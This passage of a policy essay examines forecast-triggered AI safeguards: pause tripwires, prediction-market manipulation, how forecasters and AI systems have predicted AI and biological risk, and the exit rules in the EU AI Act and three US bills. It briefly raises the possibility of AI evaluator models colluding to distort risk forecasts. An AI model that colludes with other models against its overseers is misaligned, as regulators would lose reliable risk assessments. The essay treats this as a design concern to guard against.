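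Forecasters who score well on such questions may still be poor at forecasting catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* assessed 169 superforecasters and subject experts, who had forecast long-term risks in 2022, on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Choosing the most accurate participants would therefore not have shown whether the high or the low estimates of existential risk were better. Abaluck's intermediate events should help because they are closer to the disasters in question, but he says the evaluators' ability to forecast catastrophic risk still needs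 to be validated.

The evaluators may also make the same mistakes, because they would read the same records and frontier models are trained on much of the same text. Averaging ten forecasts with independent errors reduces the typical error by about two thirds. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, averaging reduces it by only a quarter, and adding more evaluators cannot raise the reduction above 29%. Abaluck wants evaluators of varied origin, hidden from the laboratories, but he offers this as a defence against collusion between models. The superforecasters he would add are probably a better defence against shared error, which is a reason to keep them even after the models match their accuracy.

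### Whether the pause would help

A regulator who knows only that the forecast risk is 12% if work continues can't tell how much a pause would reduce it. The tripwire fires regardless. A pause that cut the risk to 2% would remove most of the danger, but one that cut it only to 11%, perhaps because rivals are close behind, would achieve very little.

The conditional forecast can also mislead because the probability of an event when you observe an action can differ from its probability when you carry the action out. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight stresses this difference in the post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, largely because they are also richer, thinner and healthier. Similarly, if OpenAI released GPT-7 without safeguards, that would suggest it had become careless in other respects,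 and an accurate forecast would include the danger from that carelessness. Requiring the safeguards would not remove all of that danger.

Abaluck acknowledges that a regulator would ideally know how each measure changes the risk. He settles for the simpler conditional forecast because that effect depends heavily on the measure's details. In his view, this forecast shows that some action is needed but not which one. However, his proposal already specifies the action. The agency could define a standard pause, say three months with an audit, and ask the evaluators for the risk with and without it. Their estimate of the pause's effect would be uncertain, but a regulator that orders the pause is relying on a guess about that effect anyway.

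*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on that guess. It divides the danger into two parts. One builds up for as long as a dangerous model is running, and the other comes from each advance to a stronger model. A pause stops the advances but leaves existing models running. If nobody learns to make models safer in the meantime, the pause only postpones the second danger while the first continues.

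Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. He uses the AI Futures Project's guess of a 75% chance of catastrophe and a monthly risk limit close to the project's 1%. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That takes about 17 months if a company puts all its computing power into safety research. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the company has 30 months in total. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone take 34 months, so no policy can keep the risk below the limit without losing the lead.

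The same forecast can therefore justify a pause in one case but not the other. Whether a pause is justified also depends on what companies do with their chips during it, which Abaluck does not specify. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause, companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. In Gan's model, that produces no new safety knowledge.

### Prediction markets

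Abaluck would give the evaluators prices from public prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price roughly indicates the event's probability. He also suggests that laboratories run internal markets and give employees money that they must use to trade. A market could replace the evaluators as certifier, because traders lose money when they are wrong.

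Few suitable markets exist. Fradkin and colleagues explain that traders avoid markets with few participants, and without traders, prices carry little information. The problem is worse for markets on distant events. *How AI will save prediction markets* gives the example of a year-long contract with an expected gain of 5% when US government bonds pay 6%. A skilled trader buys the bonds and leaves the contract's wrong price uncorrected. Fradkin and colleagues want AI companies, other large firms and philanthropists to pay people who make trading easier. These sponsors would not set the market price, but nobody yet knows how much money they would need to provide.

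Markets can also be manipulated. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 markets on the site Manifold to a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, a bet that lowered it by five, or no bet. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A similar bet could trigger a pause by moving a price from 7% to 12%, or prevent one by moving it from 12% to 7%. Markets with more traders, or with an outside source of probabilities, were harder to move. The evaluators' forecasts could be that outside source if the regulator published them.

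Traders who work inside a laboratory might change the event they are betting on. For example, an engineer could bet on a release date and then delay the release. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models this problem. In a market on extinction, the price would be close to zero whatever the risk, because nobody could collect the winnings.

Using the price to make the decision distorts the price further. For example, traders might bet on whether a release will cause a disaster, with everyone getting a refund if the release does not go ahead. They think the model is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 16% risk, so the average risk is 8%. They also expect tests to show whether the model is dangerous before the decision, and they expect the regulator to block it if it is. Anyone who buys a share now will get a refund if the model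 is dangerous and lose the money if it is harmless. Buyers cannot profit, so the price stays near zero even though the risk is 8%.

Dynomight made this argument with coins, and Bolton Bailey then tested it in a real experiment. One coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. The other was a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Only the coin with the higher price would be flipped, and traders would learn which way the trick coin always landed a day before the market closed. Traders bid the trick coin's price far above the other coin's, although its odds of landing heads were slightly worse.

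Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed governing by such markets, replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that this bias arises only when traders set the price first, new information comes next, and the decision comes last. He would let insiders trade and would announce each decision just before making it. Where the timing is uncertain, he would hold a market at every possible decision point and include waiting as an option. In Bailey's experiment, the prices were indeed right by the time the market closed. A regulator could follow Hanson's advice by scheduling reviews, but a tripwire that can fire on any day is prone to the bias.

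*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concludes that even well-designed decision markets of one common type need human reviewers, because people who propose a decision can distort the prices. Markets are therefore more useful as evidence for the evaluators than as an automatic trigger for a regulator.

### Resuming work, and the case for a speed limit

Abaluck's exit rule improves on the one Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4, which required showing that a capability was absent. Under his rule, a company can resume while some danger remains, and the regulator must keep requesting new forecasts. Requiring the forecast to stay low for a fixed period also reduces the effect of chance. If each weekly forecast has a one-in-five chance of being wrongly low and the errors are independent, four wrongly low forecasts in a row would occur about once in 600 attempts. The real protection is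 weaker because an evaluator could misread the same research notes in the same way every week.

Abaluck does not say how far the forecast must fall before work can resume. If work stops at 10% and resumes just below it, a company whose risk hovers around that level could stop and start repeatedly. A lower threshold for resuming would prevent this. He also does not say whether the auditors could keep a company paused after the forecast falls.

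A long pause can make resuming more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples every year, and four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. A company that resumed after a year would advance at twice its earlier pace if it went back to using half of its computing power for capability research. If it used an eighth, it would advance at its earlier pace and could use much of the rest for safety. The forecast for resuming needs to specify what share the company will use for capability research.

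This suggests limiting the pace of development instead of switching it off and on. Abaluck cites *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), which models a regulator and a company that is more willing to take risks than society is. People can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may do irreversible harm, or by waiting, which delays its benefits. The best policy in the model caps how far the company can scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

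The cap works even when the company knows more than the regulator. A company that goes slower than the cap does so because it sees value in waiting for more information, and society, being more cautious, gains from the delay too. The regulator therefore needs no extra taxes or penalties below the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case result, whatever the company learns and however much more risk it will accept than society would. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, so the regulator doesn't need to commit to it in advance.

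The proof assumes that the company cannot distort the regulator's information, and Abaluck's penalties are meant to prevent such distortion. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. Abaluck's evaluators could supply some of the evidence for adjusting it. A full pause is then the limit's lowest setting, but under a pause nobody learns anything more from scaling up. If the limit moves gradually, a forecast that rises from 9% to 11% would slow a company slightly. Under a single 10% tripwire, the same rise would stop its work altogether, even though two points is well within any evaluator's likely error.

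## How well AI capabilities have been forecast

A forecast trigger is only useful if its probabilities are accurate enough to act on. The possible certifiers are subject experts, superforecasters, research groups with their own models of AI progress and, as Abaluck proposes, AI systems. Group forecasts have a good record on general questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Forecasts about AI have a more mixed record. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, but some of them overestimated how much those abilities would help people do dangerous things.

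### Biological risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, then the largest survey of experts on AI and biological weapons. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

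The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% assuming that an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers. With the 0.4% threshold from the earlier example, a regulator who trusted the median expert would act only on the second estimate.

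Most participants in the survey thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If developers had followed a rule to start building safeguards a year before the expected date, they would have begun in about 2029, four years after the capability arrived.

The 1.5% estimate was still usable because it was a conditional forecast that did not depend on when a model would pass the test. A regulator could have adopted it as soon as o3's result came out. That approach combines the two kinds of trigger, with testers establishing the capability and forecasters estimating the harm that would follow.

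Experts in the survey also estimated how much safeguards would help. In a separate scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their model weights private and guarded against jailbreaks, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By this estimate, the measures would prevent about two thirds of the expected loss, which gives a value for e in the cost-loss rule.

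Exit rules should be based on the forecast risk without the safeguards. With the safeguards in place, the risk is back near its starting level, but it would return to 1.25% if a regulator took this as a reason to lift them.

### A test score and a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit, later tested whether language models that do well on virology questions help novices in a laboratory. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while the others also had several language models from the summer of 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

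Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result.

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but they expected the smallest relative gain from AI, about a third. The superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. If a regulator had set a trigger at a forecast gain of 50%, the superforecasters' forecasts would have wrongly triggered it, but the virologists' would not have. The groups were small, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

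The same people put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, then lowered it to 0.2% after learning the result. But o3 had matched the virologists by then, so the earlier survey's conditional forecast implied a chance closer to 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, and AI companies had switched on safeguards in the meantime. Still, the gap suggests that the first group gave too much weight to a written test.

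It is probably better to condition a forecast of harm on the result of a laboratory trial. When Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median risk estimate rose to 0.7%, above the example threshold. Most participants did not expect such a large effect soon. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

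### Forecasts that ran late

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress on benchmarks and revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser extent. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

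Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026.

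Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains on hard tests. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

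The misses are less independent than they look. If one trend drives mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue, a forecaster who misjudged that trend will be late on all three. Todd also mostly compares central estimates with outcomes, which does not show whether the forecasters' probabilities were well calibrated.

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress earlier, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. On all three AI benchmarks in the tournament, models scored higher than most participants expected. Subject experts had given the actual outcomes probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, while superforecasters had given them 9%, 7% and 20%. The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so a regulator could not have seen the superforecasters' weakness on AI from their overall score.

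How much this lateness matters depends on the probability required to trigger a safeguard. A low-burden safeguard triggered when one of those outcomes was at least 5% likely would have started in all three cases under either group's forecasts, while a measure that required 50% would never have started. Forecasters who underestimate AI can therefore still certify triggers for low-burden measures, as long as they give fast progress a reasonable probability. They are much less useful for triggering a training pause that needs a high probability to justify it. A rule based on a median arrival date has the same weakness, because it requires a 50% probability regardless of how burdensome the safeguard is.

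Standing panels can correct their forecasts because they answer similar questions repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In the spring of 2026 it asked about METR's time horizon, which measures how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

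The panel has slowly come to expect faster progress. On a ten-level scale of technological impact, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Surveying such a panel quarterly or yearly might be enough for a slow-moving hazard, but an AI forecast can be out of date before it is published.

### Forecasts that ran early

Some well-known predictions have overestimated AI progress. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions and marked four as missed. The misses included predictions that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site collects the most publicized predictions, so the list probably exaggerates how often people expect too much.

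*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a fairer test because it contains many specific numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

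Forecasters were also right to expect little change in GDP and employment by now. A regulator therefore cannot correct forecasts by making every predicted date earlier. That change would have improved forecasts of benchmark scores but worsened those of the laboratory trial.

### One group's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts several times a year, so its record shows how a trigger tied to one group's forecasts would have behaved. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the group's dates had barely changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

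Three months later, the group sharply revised its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would prefer having such a system and no human researchers to having the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

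The largest single reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, from which the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They concluded that the model was wrong, rather than that something unlikely had happened, but they had not worked out why. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. If the true acceleration is nearer the bottom of its range, the forecast dates may well move later.

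Suppose a regulator had planned to impose a safety measure once the group put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50% or higher. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast was at that level and his colleagues' were below it. By November, all their forecasts were above it. If one new measurement can change forecasts this much, the regulator needs an exit rule that can respond just as quickly. Otherwise, the regulator will be stuck with the safety measure if the measurement proves wrong.

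### AI systems as forecasters

Much of the evidence on AI forecasters comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions are only about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data. About half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest concern data series such as share prices. *ForecastBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that expert forecasters clearly outperformed the best language model at the time on a sample of 200 questions.

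The benchmark now reports scores on an index that subtracts the square root of the Brier score from one and multiplies the result by 100. Someone who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The published scores also adjust for question difficulty. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reported that by 11 August the best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

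The human score dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered once, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, which these participants hardly did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026.

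A bigger problem for a regulator is that most systems on the leaderboard see the current market price with each market question. Dominus calculates that repeating that price would score 70.9, and that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse. The institute's own baseline models, which are weaker than the leading systems, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. There is no liquid market on whether a particular model will cause an epidemic, so a regulator would want to know how the best systems do without a price.

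Abaluck extended the benchmark's 2024 comparison into 2025 and 2026, when there were no new human forecasts. He linked the two periods through Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which both answered questions in six rounds, with GPT-4.1's Brier score better by a steady 0.015. To avoid choosing winners in hindsight, he used earlier results to predict which model would do best in each round. The best models had improved significantly since 2024 (p = 0.013), though he still placed them below superforecasters. The comparison with people depends on the single round of human forecasts from 2024 and on the gap between the two models staying the same over time. None of these models could read a company's internal records, so the results do not test the main advantage Abaluck expects his evaluators to have.

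A competition on the forecasting site Metaculus offers a more recent comparison with human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so a regulator who assembles many evaluators should choose them carefully rather than rely on how many there are.

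AI systems are therefore about as good as excellent human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers the next problem to be how quickly this skill declines on unusual questions. The first type he lists is conditional forecasts, which Abaluck's trigger relies on.

### Two panels and one threshold

More data will not necessarily make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely about AI. Some differences between groups are also predictable. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. An official who knows this can influence the forecast by choosing whom to ask.

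Risk forecasts can differ greatly. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts rated 18 of 24 AI risks as more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts. Spread evenly, 10% over five years is about 2% a year, while the forecasters in the laboratory study ended at 0.2% a year for a large outbreak. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Queensland experts counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe.

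The safeguard in the earlier example costs $20 million and prevents $5 billion of damage if the event happens, so its threshold is a 0.4% probability of the event. If the first panel is right, the safeguard prevents $10 million of damage on average, a net loss of $10 million. If the second panel is right, it prevents $100 million on average, a net gain of $80 million. A law would therefore forbid the safeguard if it named the first panel as certifier and require it if it named the second.

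The regulator can also average the two panels' forecasts. The simple average is 1.1%, well above the 0.4% threshold. A weighted average reaches the threshold once the second panel has a weight of one ninth, so the regulator should act unless it is almost 90% sure that the first panel is right. If the safeguard cost $100 million, however, the threshold would be 2%, and the simple average would be too low to justify it.

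Waiting to see which panel is right would take too long. The chance of ten years passing without the event is 98% if the first panel is right and 82% if the second is. Ten years without the event would therefore raise the odds in favour of the first panel by only a fifth. Raising them tenfold would take more than 120 years without the event.

The rule for combining forecasts within a panel can decide the outcome, just as the choice of panel can. In the laboratory study, the middle half of the initial estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The median of 0.3% was below the example threshold, but the mean would have been above it if the highest quarter of the estimates averaged more than 1.3%. Lawmakers should therefore choose the panel and the rule before they see any forecasts.

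## Early triggers in the EU AI Act and in US bills

The best-known trigger in the EU AI Act depends on a number that developers can calculate themselves, so it doesn't require a panel of forecasters. The Act puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, if they present "systemic risk", even if nobody has shown that they have already caused harm. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, defines systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from models with an equivalent impact.

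The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to break its safeguards. The developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. The duties alone do not stop a company from training or selling a model, so under the cost-loss rule a fairly crude trigger can be good enough.

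### From a planned training run to a designation

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model presents systemic risk if technical tests and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Because compute is only a proxy for ability, developers can argue against the presumption, and the Commission can designate models trained with less.

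One step in the EU AI Act relies on a forecast. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that its model will cross it, according to *Article 52* (the Commission's online text, which includes amendments up to July 2026). *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon's copy of the Act, justifies this on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing power in advance. The forecast is easy because the company is predicting how it will use its own chips, and a mistaken one leads to little more than some paperwork.

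The developer may argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model counts as a systemic-risk model. A developer that notifies before training has no finished model to test, so its arguments must rest on predictions, such as extrapolations from smaller models. Early notice therefore gives the Commission more time but leaves the developer with weaker evidence for an exception.

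The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. To issue an alert under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. An alert lets the Commission investigate but does not oblige it to designate the model. The criteria for designation include benchmark results, the size of the model and its number of business users, but none is a probability of disaster.

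Suppose that on 4 January 2027 a company reserves enough chips for a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations. It has to notify the Commission by 18 January. In the spring it runs short of money and stops training at 9 × 10^24. The notification was a false alarm, and there are no systemic-risk obligations to lift, because the model never met the compute condition. However, better algorithms have made the model as capable as its larger rivals, so the scientific panel sends an alert, and the Commission designates the model as presenting systemic risk on 1 September 2027.

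The company can request a reassessment from 1 March 2028 if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. It might show that newer models are far ahead and that most of its business customers have left. The first point matters because systemic risk is defined relative to the most advanced models. The Commission can choose whether to reassess, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation on 1 May, the company cannot ask again until 1 November. If the second request succeeds, the Commission takes the model off its public list at least 14 months after designating it.

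This exit is slow, and the developer has to do most of the work. It is also poorly suited to correcting a false alarm, because an argument that the Commission misread the evidence in September 2027 would not count as new, and the company would have to take it to the EU courts. Reassessment is available only for models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). If the company had finished the larger run and failed to rebut the presumption, it would have no express right under Article 52 to ask again, however far its model had fallen behind.

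Stronger intervention depends more on findings about the particular model. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and, if the results raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

### The forecasts in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, relies much more on forecasts. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

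Signatories to the Code normally divide each systemic risk into tiers, defined by capabilities they can measure, with at least one tier that the current model has not reached. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other developers. Signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They also describe in advance the safeguards that each tier would require. The estimate helps a company decide when to start building those safeguards, but the Code does not set the probability at which it must start.

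When signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but it mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a factor to consider. A company whose earlier assessments had underestimated the risk would therefore have a reason to widen its margin.

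If a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, it must take measures before going ahead, which can include holding back or withdrawing the model. The second condition is a forecast trigger with no numerical threshold, and the company itself certifies whether it has been met. The Commission's AI Office receives each company's framework, so it could compare the estimated dates with what happened and keep a record of how well calibrated the estimates were, though the public may see only a summary of the framework.

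Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission replied that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in their own way. Meta has a point about the estimated dates, because the Act does not explicitly require developers to predict when their models will reach the next tier. But such an estimate takes little effort, and it is hard to see how a company could have safeguards ready on time without one.

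### Provisional measures against AI systems

Articles 79 to 81 of the Act cover AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and national authorities act first. An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it, even if it has not yet caused harm. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the authority must take provisional measures in its own country, which can include a ban, and notify the Commission and the other member states.

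Other countries' authorities and the Commission then have three months from the notification to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified. If someone objects, the Commission consults the country and the company and decides within six months of the notification. If the Commission upholds the measure, the other member states must restrict the system too. Otherwise, the country that imposed it must withdraw it. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, the deadlines are 30 and 60 days.

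Article 80 covers companies that classify their own systems as not high-risk and so avoid most of the rules. An authority that disagrees can evaluate the system, require the company to comply, and fine the company if it chose the classification to avoid its duties.

These national measures are provisional, but authorities impose them after finding a breach, not in response to a forecast. The Commission then reviews whether the national response was justified, which doesn't depend on whether a predicted event occurs. If nobody objects, a provisional measure becomes lasting without any reassessment of the danger. For now, authorities can use the procedure mainly against prohibited practices, because a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

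### Three bills in the US Congress

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce their bills in the next one.

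*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who assesses the danger | What the government could block | How a restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Private verifiers with a government licence | In an emergency, a model's development, use or release | In the July text, after 45 or 90 days unless renewed, or earlier if the risk passes |
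| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Release of an advanced model without approval | The government approves the model |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; growth in capabilities beyond set bounds | The sponsors promise due process |

The July version of FRONTIER has the most detailed exit rule. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days, while a final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it when the company meets them or the risk has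 passed. The company can demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

An order under FRONTIER lapses unless the government makes a new finding, whereas a designated developer in the EU keeps its duties unless it presents new reasons to remove them. This difference suits the two measures, because suspending a model is a much greater burden than testing it and reporting incidents. But a provisional order and a final order would last only 135 days in total, and laboratory trials of biological risk can take longer than that. The Secretary might then have to renew the order on much the same evidence, or let it lapse before the best evidence arrived.

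The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a vague trigger. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". This is a forecast trigger, since the Secretary can act before any harm occurs, but the definition gives no minimum probability or time frame. One Secretary could suspend a model over a 1% risk within a year, while another could wait for a 50% risk within a week.

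The verifiers would instead check whether a very large developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage is $10 billion. If a $20 million safeguard would halve that risk, it would prevent $5 billion in expected damage, so the cost-loss rule would clearly favor adding it. The verifiers' standard, which only compares total benefits with total risk, would not require the safeguard.

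A verifier also has conflicting incentives. It has a reason to be lenient because the developer hires it, but it can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The bill lists no comparable penalty for false alarms. It is hard to predict which incentive would be stronger. The bill would require a government auditor to report every year on the verifiers' independence from the industry.

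Compute also determines which models FRONTIER covers. The July text sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and lets the regulator raise it but not lower it. As algorithms improve, dangerous models may increasingly fall below even the original figure. In the EU, the Commission can address this by designating a model regardless of its compute.

MONITOR is closer to a licensing system, because a model stays unreleased until the government approves it. Under an emergency power, a model stays available until an official decides that it is too dangerous. MONITOR's restriction therefore starts without a forecast, but ending it requires the government to make a judgement about future danger. If the evidence is unclear, the delay falls on the developer instead of the public. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

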